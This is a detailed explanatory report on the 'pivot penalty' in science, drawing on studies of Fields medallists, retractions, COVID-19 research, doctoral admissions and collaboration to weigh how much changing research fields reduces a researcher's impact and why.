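These figures describe how individual papers fare. A researcher who changes fields may also write fewer papers, because learning a new subject takes time. The clearest evidence comes from winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, which is awarded every four years to people under 40.

*Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared Fields Medal winners with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the winners published less than the contenders and began to study unfamiliar topics.

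*Prizes and Productivity* (2014), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, reports that the mathematicians' citations and the number of students they mentored fell noticeably, as did their number of papers. The winners moved between subfields of mathematics far more than the contenders did, and Borjas and Doran attributed about half of the fall in output to this.

Comparing medallists with contenders is stronger than comparing them with ordinary mathematicians, because medallists and contenders had such similar records before the award. But the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the medal than about the effect of changing topics. The medal freed the winners to try new subjects, but it probably also brought invitations, duties and less need to prove themselves, any of which could have reduced their output. Borjas and Doran could observe the total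 decline directly, but they had to estimate how much of it was due to the new topics.

If moving reduces both the number of papers and the chance that each one succeeds, the losses compound. Suppose a scientist would write ten papers in three years, each with a 5% chance of being a hit, and a move cuts this to eight papers with a 3% chance each. The number of papers falls by 20% and the hit rate by 40%, so the expected number of hits falls by 52%, from 0.5 to 0.24.

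Mathematicians may not be typical. They rarely need expensive equipment, so changing fields takes them mainly time, while an experimental scientist may also have to replace a laboratory. But as NBER notes, a prize in the physical sciences can bring funding that raises the winner's output. The medallists were also relatively young and already had the highest honour in their discipline, so they could risk a few unproductive years more easily than most scientists.

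## Whether moving causes the loss

The rival explanation for the pivot penalty is that large moves and low impact share a cause. For example, a researcher who is running out of ideas may write weaker papers and also be more likely to change fields.

Side projects can create the same pattern. A researcher might spend two years on a paper in their own subject and a few weekends helping a friend in another department. The friend's paper will count as a large pivot and probably attract fewer citations, perhaps because the researcher put little work into it. Hill and colleagues compared papers that one person published in the same year, but that comparison cannot rule out such differences in effort.

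The bias could also run the other way. In Yu and colleagues' study of physicists, larger changes of direction went with rising citations, perhaps because a run of successful papers gave some of them the security to try something new. Xiang and colleagues found that doctoral applicants who change subject are slightly less likely to be admitted. Exhausted ideas are an unlikely reason for this, since few applicants have a line of research to exhaust.

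### Retractions as a push

For their natural experiment, Hill and colleagues used retractions, which occur when a journal or the authors withdraw a paper because of fraud, error or some other problem. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, describe a famous case. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and researchers around the world began to build on the result. When the paper was retracted less than a year later, some of these researchers left the field and others moved to neighbouring lines of work.

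Hill and colleagues started with 13,455 papers retracted from 1975 to 2020 and found the researchers who had cited each one before the year of its retraction. They left out each paper's own authors, because a retraction can damage their careers directly. This left 164,988 researchers, of whom 18,505 had cited the same retracted paper at least twice and so had probably relied on it more.

They then built a comparison group from people who had cited other papers in the same journal and year, but not the retracted one. They matched the two groups on how many papers each person had published before the retraction and how fast they had published them. The comparison group had 162,793 members.

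The calculation, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as getting older, drops out. After the retraction date, the average pivot size of the comparison group fell by 0.017, allowing for general trends from year to year. Among the researchers who had cited a retracted paper, it rose by 0.008. The estimated effect of the retraction is the gap between these two changes, 0.025. Hill and colleagues estimated the effect on impact in the same way:

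| Effect of the retraction | Researchers who had cited the paper at least once | Researchers who had cited it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot size | +0.025 | +0.037 |
| Hit rate | −0.4 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Hit rate, counting only the first two years of citations | −0.7 percentage points | −1.1 percentage points |
| Citations relative to the average for the field and year | −0.041 | −0.061 |

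The shifts in pivot size are small because most of these researchers had cited the retracted paper only once, and many had no reason to alter their plans. An average shift of 0.025 could come from one researcher in ten moving by 0.25 while the other nine did not move.

Researchers who had relied more on a retracted paper moved further and lost more impact after the retraction. The rival explanation, that researchers move because they have run out of good ideas, doesn't easily explain this pattern. There is little reason to expect their ideas to run out in the same year that a journal retracts someone else's paper.

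### From the push to an estimate

If a retraction lowers later impact only by making people move, the effect of moving is the change in hit rate divided by the change in pivot size:

−0.004 / 0.025 = −0.16

Hill and colleagues did this division with unrounded figures by two-stage least squares, controlling for person and year, and got −0.164. For researchers who had cited the paper at least twice, they got −0.191. Both estimates are for a move across the whole scale, from 0 to 1. A move from 0.5 to 0.7, the typical difference between a paper in a familiar broad field and one in a new one, is a fifth of that distance. By the first estimate, it would lower the hit rate by about 3.3 percentage points, or between 2.3 and 4.2 points allowing for sampling error alone.

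The calculation assumes that a retraction has no other way of harming a researcher's later work. It is very sensitive to that assumption because dividing by 0.025 multiplies any error by 40. If a retraction lowers the hit rate by 0.1 percentage points through some other route, the estimate grows by 0.04, which is as large as the whole slope Hill and colleagues found when comparing papers by the same person.

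Retractions can reduce citations by another route, by affecting the surrounding field. Azoulay and colleagues studied 1,104 retractions in biomedicine and about 60,000 related, unretracted papers. After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by about 6% compared with 110,000 other papers from the same journals and periods, and the decline grew over time. Citations fell when the retraction cast doubt on the findings, but not when the cause was plagiarism or a publisher's error. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

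Reputation seems to be part of the reason. Related papers suffered more after fraud than after honest mistakes, even when the retracted findings were worthless in both cases. Scientists in industry, who probably care less about academic standing, also reacted much less than academics. A researcher who stays in such a field may therefore lose citations and funding, and the division would wrongly include that loss in the effect of moving.

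Researchers who had cited a retracted paper lost citations equal to 4.1% of an average paper's. As a rough calculation, suppose every paper they later wrote in the affected area lost 6% of an average paper's citations. If a quarter of their later papers were in that area, the damage to the area would explain about 37% of their loss. If half were, it would explain about 73%. If the same proportions apply to the hit rate, the loss due to a move from 0.5 to 0.7 would be about 2.1 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second, rather than 3.3. Half is probably too high for most people who had cited the paper only once. The 6% comes from papers published before the retraction, and new papers may lose more or less.

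Hill and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. A retraction can also reduce citations to a researcher's earlier papers, which lowers the starting point and hides some of the later fall. To limit this, they counted only citations from each paper's first two years, which for most earlier papers had passed before the retraction. The estimated fall in the hit rate then grew from 0.4 to 0.7 points, as expected from this bias.

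But this check does not help with new papers on a devalued topic. Also, dividing the larger fall by the same change in pivot size implies that a move from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the hit rate by 5.3 points, which is more than the entire hit rate of an average paper. Either these researchers had unusually high hit rates to begin with, or some of the harm did not come from moving.

The problem is more obvious in a smaller study of psychologists, also by Hill and colleagues. In 2015 a large collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies from 2008, and 64 of the attempts failed. Hill and colleagues compared 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failed studies before then with people who had cited other papers from the same three journals and year. The 843 researchers' average pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points.

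The same division now implies that a move from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is also so imprecise that its margin of error runs from a loss twice that size to a small gain. The psychology study supports the claim that people moved and their impact fell, but it provides almost no evidence of how much of the fall came from moving. Doubts about a whole area of psychology may well have hurt researchers who stayed in it.

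### Political pressure and new competitors

Two other studies of external pressure have the same problem. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the tensions between the United States and China, including the China Initiative, a US Department of Justice programme against suspected economic espionage. It compares 6,926 scientists in the United States who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came from other countries.

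From 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors moved further from their usual topics than the comparison group. Their citation impact fell and stayed lower, and larger pivots were associated with lower impact. But they also received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group, and fewer of them were still publishing by the end of 2021 (92%, compared with 95%). Losing funding or working under suspicion could have reduced their impact even if they had never changed topic.

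After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Soviet mathematicians came to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2015) found in *Cognitive Mobility* that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received large numbers of these newcomers. Borjas and Doran link the moves to diminishing returns, because each person has less left to find as more people work on the same questions.

This is good evidence that researchers leave when their prospects get worse, as the rival explanation supposes. It also shows why a mathematician's earlier record can be the wrong benchmark for a move. Someone who left a crowded field and lost citations may still have done better than they would have by staying, because staying had become less rewarding. A fair test compares what the person achieved after the move with what they could have achieved in the old field over the same period.

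### Four ways of estimating the same move

The table shows the loss each method implies for a move from a pivot size of 0.5 to 0.7. The last column compares each loss with the average hit rate of 5%.

| Method | Fall in hit rate | Share of the average hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing papers by different people | 1.5 points | 30% |
| Comparing papers by the same person | 0.8 points | 17% |
| Comparing papers by the same person in the same journal | 0.6 points | 12% |
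| Using retractions | 3.3 points | 66% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the samples. Hill and colleagues calculated the smaller three figures from the same 3.7 million author-paper records, which cover 2005 to 2010 and include only authors who published repeatedly in the same journals. The retraction figure comes from 5.8 million records over a longer period, for people who had cited either a paper that was later retracted or another paper from the same journal. Hit rates and reasons for moving may differ between these groups.

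The 1.5-point figure overstates one person's expected loss because it includes differences between people. The 0.6-point figure probably understates it, because moving can make it harder to publish in good journals, and a comparison within a single journal leaves that loss out.

The retraction figure should be higher than the others if damage to the old field accounts for part of the loss, but there are two other reasons to expect it to be higher. First, a retraction forces people to move without much preparation, whereas most researchers choose when and where to move, so their moves should go better on average. Second, pivot size is an imprecise measure, partly because it treats minor co-authors the same as lead authors. Random errors of this kind make an ordinary slope look flatter than it is. The retraction method largely avoids that problem because it compares the averages of large groups.

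For someone planning a move, the same-person figure of 0.8 points remains the most reasonable starting point. The retraction evidence adds a reason to believe that moving itself causes some of the loss. The retraction estimate would fall below 0.8 points only if about three-quarters of the harm that followed retractions came from something other than moving, which is possible, but a large share. None of these methods can fully separate unfamiliarity from low effort on side projects, although a retraction gives researchers little reason to put less effort into new papers.

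### COVID-19 as a pull

Unlike retractions, which push researchers out of an old subject, the COVID-19 pandemic drew them into a new one, and few of them can have moved because their previous work was failing. Hill, Yin and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020 by searching titles and abstracts. The preprint of their study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), reports a median pivot size of 0.82 for these papers, compared with 0.60 for other papers from that year.

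The papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by the journals that published them. They scored each journal by the share of its papers from 2000 to 2019 that became hits. COVID-19 papers scored higher than other papers with the same pivot size, so working on an urgent subject brought an advantage. But in both groups, the expected hit rate fell by about 60% from the smallest pivots to the largest.

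In 83% of fields, researchers who took up COVID-19 had done higher-impact work beforehand, on average, than colleagues who did not. The penalty remained substantial when Hill and colleagues controlled for authors' past impact, career length, team size, new collaborators and funding all at once.

The pandemic is still weaker evidence about causes than the retractions are. It affected all of science at once, so there is no untouched group of researchers for comparison. Hill and colleagues partly made up for this by matching researchers. For example, they paired 6,406 researchers who began publishing in 2005 and worked on COVID-19 in 2020 with the same number who didn't work on it but had started in the same year and field and published similar amounts. But matching can't account for why one researcher took up the subject and another did not. Many researchers also wrote their COVID-19 papers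 quickly alongside their normal work, so the papers with the largest pivots may have received the least effort. Journal scores also reflect what editors accepted in 2020, when they badly wanted papers on the virus, more than what readers later found useful.

The penalty was also far less consistent across fields for COVID-19 papers. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of the 111 fields that had at least 20 such papers, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers from 2020. If pivot size made no difference, about half of the fields would show a negative relationship by chance, so 59.5% is not much more than chance would produce.

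Small samples probably explain some of this. With 20 or 30 papers, a couple of unusual ones can reverse a trend. In many fields, almost nobody had worked on coronaviruses before, so nearly all the COVID-19 papers were large pivots and there were few small ones to compare them with. The overall decline of about 60% may then come mostly from a few large fields, such as medicine, where some authors already knew the subject well. A large pivot may also carry a smaller penalty when a subject is so new that hardly anyone has experience with it. We can't tell from the field counts which explanation is right, but they make it unsafe to assume that the overall penalty applies to every field's response to a new problem.

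### Objections from a public review

The Unjournal's evaluator praised the study's broad applicability, strong data and relevance to policy, as quoted in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), but also raised four concerns. The 2024 preprint already included checks that largely answer two of them, about late rewards and about using journals to measure distance. The other two, about journals' changing preferences and the neglected benefits of pivoting, are harder to settle.

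Hill and colleagues found that the penalty shrank by only 26% when they compared one person's papers within the same journal. Editors may therefore cause some of the loss by sending outsiders' papers to weaker journals, but most of it remains among papers that passed the same journal's review. The similar trend in patents is still better evidence on whether changing preferences have made the penalty steeper over the decades.

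The concern about benefits remains largely unanswered. Hill and colleagues measured citations, publication, use in patents and market value, but a move can have benefits that none of these capture. For example, Li and colleagues found that among scientists who kept to their old topics, those with Chinese co-authors lost more funding than the comparison group. Among scientists who changed topics, the two groups received similar amounts of federal funding. Changing topics may therefore have protected some scientists' funding even if it reduced their citations, although those who changed topics may have differed in other ways too. Pivoting gave early-career scientists and scientists of Asian descent no clear protection, and in the fields most exposed to the tensions it was associated with even larger losses of funding.

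## Why the penalty arises: missing knowledge, missing reputation and sceptical gatekeepers

If researchers lose impact when they change fields, the cause may be the work they produce or how other people receive it. Newcomers may know too little about the new field, and so repeat old results, miss useful methods or pick questions that insiders have already settled. If so, their papers should differ from insiders' papers, and even readers who don't care about the author's reputation should find them less useful.

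Alternatively, newcomers may write good papers but get little notice because nobody in the field knows them. If so, the penalty should be smaller when they publish where readers already know their work, and smallest for young researchers, who have little reputation to lose.

Editors, reviewers and admissions committees may also set a higher bar for outsiders. If they do, the outsiders they accept should later do better than the insiders they accept. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some results fit two of them equally well.

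### Unusual combinations of sources

People who know a field well tend to cite certain sources together, so a paper's references give some idea of how firmly it rests on established knowledge. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, turned this into a measurement. They start with every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, so that 20 references make 190 pairs. For each pair, they count how often papers across science cite the two journals together. They then compare the count with what chance would produce, using simulations that shuffle the citations between papers:

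z = (actual count − average count in the simulations) / standard deviation of the simulated counts

Suppose papers cite journals A and B together 900 times, while the simulations average 500 with a standard deviation of 20. The pair scores 20, which makes it a conventional combination. If papers cite A and C together only 30 times, and the simulations average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, that pair scores −3, which makes it less common than chance would predict.

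A paper's conventionality is the median of its pairs' scores. Its novelty depends on the score at the 10th percentile, the cutoff for the most unusual tenth of its pairs. A paper can be both conventional and novel. For example, an economics paper might mostly cite journals that economists routinely cite together, and add two from neuroscience.

Most papers stick closely to familiar combinations. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer than 4% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median score below zero, and only 41% had a 10th-percentile score below zero. Across 17.9 million papers, Uzzi and colleagues found that those with a very conventional base and a few unusual pairs had the greatest impact and were twice as likely to be highly cited.

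Papers that follow large pivots tend to have the unusual pairs without the conventional base. Hill and colleagues call a paper novel if its 10th-percentile score is below zero, and conventional if its median score is in the top half of all papers. Between 49% and 58% of their high-pivot papers were novel and 27% to 30% were conventional, compared with 31% and 79% of low-pivot papers.

This result doesn't follow from the definition of a pivot. A chemist could write a cardiology paper that cites only journals cardiologists always cite together, and the paper would have a pivot size of 1 but still be highly conventional. Since about half of all papers count as conventional, newcomers evidently write such papers less often than other researchers do.

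That fits the idea that newcomers don't know the standard literature. But someone who deliberately brings a method from one field into another will also cite unusual pairs of journals, one from each field, however well they know both.

Hill and colleagues also tested whether a lack of conventional combinations explains the penalty. They compared only 2010 papers with similar conventionality, in narrower and narrower bands around the middle. The table shows how far the hit rate falls between pivot sizes of 0 and 1.

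| Papers compared, by conventionality | Number of papers | Fall in hit rate | Fall with novelty and conventionality held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 50% | 379,346 | 10.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Middle 20% | 151,646 | 10.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Middle 10% | 75,868 | 10.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Middle 2% | 15,212 | 10.6 points | 10.1 points |

Even among papers that are almost equally conventional, those with large pivots are far less likely to be hits. In the middle 50%, more conventional papers had a slightly higher hit rate, but nearly 90% of that advantage disappeared when Hill and colleagues accounted for pivot size. Papers with more unusual pairs did better at any given pivot size, so novelty is not what hurts newcomers either.

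The bands leave out the least conventional papers, which include many of the large pivots, so we cannot tell from this test how much of the whole penalty is associated with low conventionality. Missing knowledge could still contribute to the penalty among equally conventional papers. Journal pairs show which literature an author cited, but a newcomer can cite the right journals and still misunderstand the field's methods or ask a question that no longer interests anyone.

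### Readers who already know the author

If newcomers lose citations because nobody knows them, the loss should be smaller in journals where they publish regularly. It is only 26% smaller there. Publishing in a familiar field gives no protection. Among papers that one person published in journals of a single field, the hit rate falls by 4.3 percentage points as pivot size rises from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 4.1 points among all of that person's papers.

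Lost reputation could still explain some of the remaining three-quarters. The regular readers of a small specialist journal probably know its frequent contributors, but a general journal has many separate audiences. If an immunologist publishes a paper on voting in a journal that covers all of science, political scientists won't know the author any better just because immunologists also read it.

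The quarter that disappears need not be reputation, either, because a journal's own standards also even out some real differences in quality.

Inventors who cite research in patents, and investors who value patents, have less reason than academics to care about an author's standing. But inventors are still less likely to cite high-pivot papers, and investors value high-pivot patents less. This is the best evidence that some of the penalty arises because the work itself is weaker. Reputation could still contribute, because inventors may hear more about papers by well-known authors.

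### Early and late careers

If lost reputation causes the penalty, the penalty should grow over a career, because a researcher with 30 years in a field has a reputation to lose by leaving it and a beginner has almost none. Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of career stage in two ways, using papers from 2010, and got opposite results.

When Hill and colleagues compare papers by different people, the penalty grows with career length. For researchers at the start of their careers, the hit rate falls by 6.4 points between pivot sizes of 0 and 1, and each further year adds about 0.1 points to the fall. Hill and colleagues call this increase small because it is only 1.6% of the starting figure, but after 20 years the fall is about 8.5 points, a third larger than at the start.

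In comparisons of papers by the same person, the youngest researchers have the largest penalty. These comparisons include only researchers who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, so that people of different ages have similar recent output.

| Years since first publication | Hit rate at a pivot size of 0 | Hit rate at a pivot size of 1 | Fall | Range allowing for sampling error |
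|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 8.9% | 3.9% | 5.0 points | 2.9 to 7.1 |
| 4 to 9 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 3.7 points | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| 10 or more | 8.0% | 4.9% | 3.1 points | 1.5 to 4.7 |

The ranges overlap a lot. If the true penalty were the same at every age, a gap this large between the youngest and oldest groups would still appear by chance about one time in seven. The table is reasonable evidence that beginners face a penalty, but weak evidence that their penalty is larger than that of older groups.

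The comparison between people probably gives a different result because it mixes the effect of moving with differences in who moves. By mid-career, many of the most successful researchers stay with a productive line of work, while some of the less successful try one subject after another. Large pivots would then look worse with age even if the penalty for moving had not grown for any individual researcher.

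Comparing papers by the same person also has a weakness. Five papers in three years is ordinary for a professor but exceptional for someone who has just started to publish, so the youngest group consists of unusually productive beginners, whose experience may not be typical.

Still, comparing papers by the same person gives no sign that waiting makes changing fields harder. The comparison is also evidence against lost reputation as the main cause, since people with one to three years of publications have had little time to build a reputation. However, doctoral students may benefit from a supervisor's reputation when they write about the supervisor's subject, and lose that benefit when they write about something else.

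### Applicants to doctoral programmes

Most applicants to doctoral programmes have even less standing as researchers, so their treatment is a better test of whether gatekeepers are wary of outsiders. Of the applications that Xiang and colleagues studied, 38.5% were for a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. Programmes accepted 15.0% of applications, and an average pivot was associated with a chance of acceptance 0.80 percentage points lower. This is a relative fall of 5.3%, or between about 1% and 9% allowing for sampling error. It is about as large as the effect of lowering an applicant's undergraduate grades by 0.06 on a four-point scale.

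Applicants who changed subject did have weaker grades, averaging 3.53 whether they moved a short way or a long way, compared with 3.61 for those who stayed. But grades explain only part of the difference in admissions. Applicants making the average pivot were 1.05 percentage points less likely to get in than others who applied to the same programme in the same year. The gap was 0.84 points after Xiang and colleagues allowed for grades, test scores and the rank of the applicant's university, and 0.80 points after they also allowed for research experience, the prominence of recommenders and demographic characteristics. Many applications lacked some of this information, so the three figures come from somewhat different groups.

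Xiang and colleagues also compared applications made by the same person to several programmes in the same year, which holds the applicant's general ability constant. Applicants again tended to do worse with programmes further from their previous degree. On the main measure of distance, though, the estimate came from only 9,575 applications and was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Even a clear result would not show why committees preferred the closer match. They might distrust outsiders, or they might judge correctly that someone with a physics degree is better prepared for physics than for sociology. A recommender from the new field seems to reduce the disadvantage, which is consistent with either explanation.

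The later progress of enrolled students helps to separate the two. If committees demanded more of outsiders than of insiders, the outsiders they admitted should have been unusually strong. Xiang and colleagues found no sign of this. At any given time, students who had made the average pivot were graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than students who had stayed in their subject, with a range from about 1% to 19%. This measure combines students who finish late with those who never finish, so it doesn't mean that 10.7% fewer of them ever graduated.

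Students who had changed subject also had no advantage in publications or citations, either on average or among the most successful 20% of each year's intake. That finding is less secure than the one on graduation, because Xiang and colleagues searched for students by name in OpenAlex and assumed that the 28.4% with no match had published nothing. Any matching errors would make a real difference harder to detect.

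These results suggest that the committees were not rejecting outsiders who would have outperformed the insiders they accepted. But the figures cover everyone who enrolled, and unfair treatment would be clearest among applicants who were barely admitted. Slow graduation could also come from extra courses or a poor fit with supervisors, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing subject caused it. They suggest that a weaker attachment to any one discipline might lead people both to change subject and to drop out.

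The data come from one large research university with many more applicants than places, and less selective universities may be more lenient. The committees' caution affects some groups more than others. Among applicants who stayed in their subject, 41.0% were not men and 7.6% belonged to under-represented minorities, compared with 47.6% and 10.1% among those who moved furthest.

### The argument about bias

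*Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields should not be given a citation penalty*, a 2025 *Nature* editorial, argues that the COVID-19 pandemic proved the value of changing direction, and that institutions should encourage and reward it. Its central demand is that researchers should be able to leave their specialism occasionally "without a penalty to their career", as quoted in Academica's summary, *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

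The word "penalty" can suggest that someone is punishing researchers who change fields, and *Penalising research innovation*, an article in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, uses similar language. Hill and colleagues' use of the term leaves open whether anyone is treating newcomers unfairly.

C. Brandon Ogbunu, an evolutionary biologist at Yale, alleges unfair treatment in Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025). Ogbunu reads the findings as support for the cynical view that recognition depends on networks and pedigree, and that scientists neither read nor trust work by people whose names they don't know. After Ogbunu joined a study of the pandemic's effect on the US prison population, a colleague questioned what it had to do with evolutionary biology.

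Ogbunu accepts that some suspicion is justified. A cell biologist who takes up linguistics must learn the field's long history and its methods, and people often overestimate their competence in subjects they know little about. On this view, part of the penalty comes from the difficulty of becoming an expert.

Hill and colleagues' evidence suggests that the difficulty of a new field accounts for more of the penalty than resistance to newcomers does. They seem to agree, according to *Risky Business*, a 2026 article from FQxI, a foundation that supports research in physics. Readers' and editors' attitudes probably account for some of the loss. Related papers lose more citations after a retraction for fraud than after one for honest error, so reputation clearly affects whom scientists cite. Part of the quarter of the penalty that disappears when papers in the same journal are compared may also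 reflect these attitudes. But if bias caused most of the penalty, it would be hard to explain why inventors and investors, who are outside academic networks, also find high-pivot work less valuable.

Evidence from peer review doesn't suggest a general hostility to work that crosses fields. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) separates a paper's topic from the knowledge it draws on. As *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?* (Hindi, 2025) reports, papers that drew on knowledge from several fields tended to have more success getting published, while papers that mixed topics did not. This is only indirect evidence about pivots, because an author may have worked across the same two fields for 20 years and be well known in both.

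An experiment could better separate reviewers' prejudice from their accurate judgement by giving them the same paper under the name of an insider or an outsider. Any difference in ratings would come from the name, because the papers would otherwise be identical. The studies of pivots compare different papers, so they can't separate the two in this way.

Ogbunu's editorial suggests that employers either reward intellectual agility directly or allow for the pivot penalty when they assess performance. This advice doesn't depend on proving bias. Even if newcomers' early papers have less impact only because learning a field takes time, a hiring committee that compares their recent citations with those of people who stayed in their field will rank them lower, and will discourage moves that may benefit the new field or the public.

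Such an allowance makes sense for judging a career, since a committee can compare someone's first papers in a new field with those of other people who moved. It makes less sense for judging a single paper, because if missing knowledge causes most of the loss, reviewers who went easier on outsiders would mainly let through more weak papers.

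## What reduces the penalty: collaborators, time in the new field and funding

Researchers who change fields can choose whom to work with, how long to stay and whether to seek funding for the move. Evidence on these choices is easy to misread, because a choice that raises the impact of everyone's work may not reduce the penalty for changing fields.

### Raising impact and reducing the penalty

Suppose small teams have a hit rate of 6% when their pivots are small and 2% when their pivots are large, while large teams have hit rates of 9% and 5%. Large teams do better by three points at either pivot size, but both kinds of team lose four points when the pivot is large, so working in a large team doesn't reduce the penalty. It would if large teams' hit rates were 9% and 8%, because they would then lose only one point.

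In the first example, a scientist who leaves a small team in an old field for a large team in a new one goes from 6% to 5%. Joining a large team in the old field would have given them 9%, so the penalty for changing fields is four percentage points, though the scientist might conclude from the one-point drop that there is almost none.

A four-point loss is 67% of the small teams' hit rate and 44% of the large teams', so large teams do lose less in relative terms. Papers with long reference lists also lost as many points as other papers, but a smaller share of their hit rate.

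News coverage tends to miss the distinction. The subheading of Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) states that extreme interest in COVID-19 was "not enough to overcome citation loss". This fairly describes the slope, although the COVID-19 comparison used the standing of journals, not citations. But a reader could conclude that working on COVID-19 gave authors no advantage, when COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size.

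### Larger teams and new co-authors

Many researchers had help when they took up COVID-19. Hill and colleagues found that papers on the virus had 1.5 more authors than was usual in their field, an increase of 28%. Researchers on these papers also worked unusually often with new co-authors. The pattern extends beyond the pandemic. Among 951,000 papers from 2020 with exactly five authors, pivot size rose with the number of new co-authors.

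Hill and colleagues divided the 2020 papers by team size and by the number of new co-authors. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to publish in better journals, but in every group, larger pivots still went with worse outcomes.

This is a weak test of whether the right collaborators help, because a new co-author is anyone the researcher has not published with before, whether or not that person knows the subject. For example, a physicist and an economist writing their first joint paper about a virus would each have a new co-author, even though neither is a virologist.

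The way Hill and colleagues measure pivots conceals some of the benefit of working with specialists. They score a paper by averaging its authors' pivot sizes, so if a newcomer who scores 0.9 writes with five specialists who each score 0.2, the paper's pivot size is about 0.32. Papers with smaller pivots have higher hit rates, so this paper has better prospects than one the newcomer writes alone, even if the slope of hit rate against pivot size stays the same.

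### Working with people who know the field

Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, compared what inventors produced in fields that were new to them with what the same inventors produced in other fields at the same company, so differences in talent or employer cannot explain the results. Inventions in the new fields combined existing ideas in more novel ways but received fewer citations. Papers that follow large pivots show the same pattern.

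Arts and Fleming found that newcomers lost fewer citations when they worked with experts. This is a flatter slope, which the comparison of team sizes did not show.

These are correlations, and expert help may not be their only cause. Experts may agree to work only with promising newcomers, or only on promising projects. An expert may also do most of the work, so that the invention succeeds even though the newcomer added little. Citations of a joint invention don't show whether the newcomer learned enough to do the next project, which someone who wants to enter a field permanently needs to know.

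Links to the new field may help even before a research career starts. Xiang and colleagues compared doctoral applicants with and without a recommender who publishes mainly in the programme's field. An average pivot was associated with a chance of admission about 1.1 percentage points lower for applicants without such a recommender and about 0.3 points lower for those with one, a 74% smaller gap.

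The estimate is imprecise. On the main measure of distance, a reduction this large would appear by chance about one time in eight if the recommender's field made no difference, but the reduction was statistically significant on the other two measures. The matching is also coarse, because the recommenders' subjects come from a list of 27 and the programmes from a list of 119. So for a short move, a professor from the applicant's old department may count as belonging to the new field.

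Xiang and colleagues suggest that the letter reassures committees that the applicant is committed to the new subject and able to do well in it. But applicants usually get such a letter by taking a course or doing research with the person who writes it, so they may also be better prepared. Either way, it makes sense to do some work in the new field before applying. A letter from a specialist who barely knows the applicant would probably help much less.

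### How collaborators affect where researchers go

Collaborators may also influence whether a researcher moves at all. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) followed 2,094 physicists who study fundamental particles and forces. The Large Hadron Collider, which opened in 2010, found only what existing theory had predicted, while experiments in astrophysics offered new opportunities. Gautheron used the wording of 186,162 abstracts to work out how each physicist divided their attention between 15 research areas in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019.

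From these shifts, Gautheron inferred how hard it was to move between each pair of areas. The inferred difficulty correlated strongly (0.76) with the knowledge gap, the share of experts in one area who had no expertise in the other. Physicists mostly moved to areas where they could reuse what they knew. One moved from neutrinos to dark matter, and now looks for signs of dark matter in the neutrinos and gamma rays it may produce.

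Physicists also changed direction more if their collaborators covered a wider range of areas than the physicists' own range would predict. The association was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and about a third as strong as the association with their own range. Physicists with diverse collaborators were more likely to enter a new area but no more likely to leave an old one, and collaborators mattered more for moves between distant areas. Gautheron suggests that working with people who know an area saves some of the effort of learning it.

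Physicists with more collaborators, by contrast, changed direction less, perhaps because many partners let them keep several lines of work going with little effort. *Off the beaten path* (Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers, 2021) linked larger networks to entering new fields among biomedical scientists and engineers at a large European university. The results may differ because the disciplines differ, or because Gautheron measures how a person's whole portfolio shifts, whereas entering a field can take a single paper.

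Neither result concerns impact. Gautheron also included only physicists with at least five papers in both periods, so the sample leaves out anyone who left the discipline. The disadvantages of leaving physics could be larger, and collaborators could matter more or less in such a move.

### Taking old collaborators along

Researchers who enter a new topic can also bring people they already work with. *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examined this among 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. It identified each physicist's topics from clusters of papers with shared references, as in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*.

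On average, 63% of a physicist's collaborators worked with them on only one topic, compared with 45% when Zeng and colleagues shuffled collaborators at random between papers from the same year. An existing collaborator had about an 11% chance of joining the physicist's next new topic, or about 25% if the two had recently published together.

The 1% of physicists with the highest average citations per paper took collaborators with them to new topics more often than usual. Of the people who had written at least ten papers with them, fewer than usual stayed in a single topic. The 1% who published the most papers showed the reverse pattern, probably because they run large groups in which each topic has its own specialists. The two groups hardly overlap, since the number of papers a physicist writes is almost unrelated to the average number of citations per paper.

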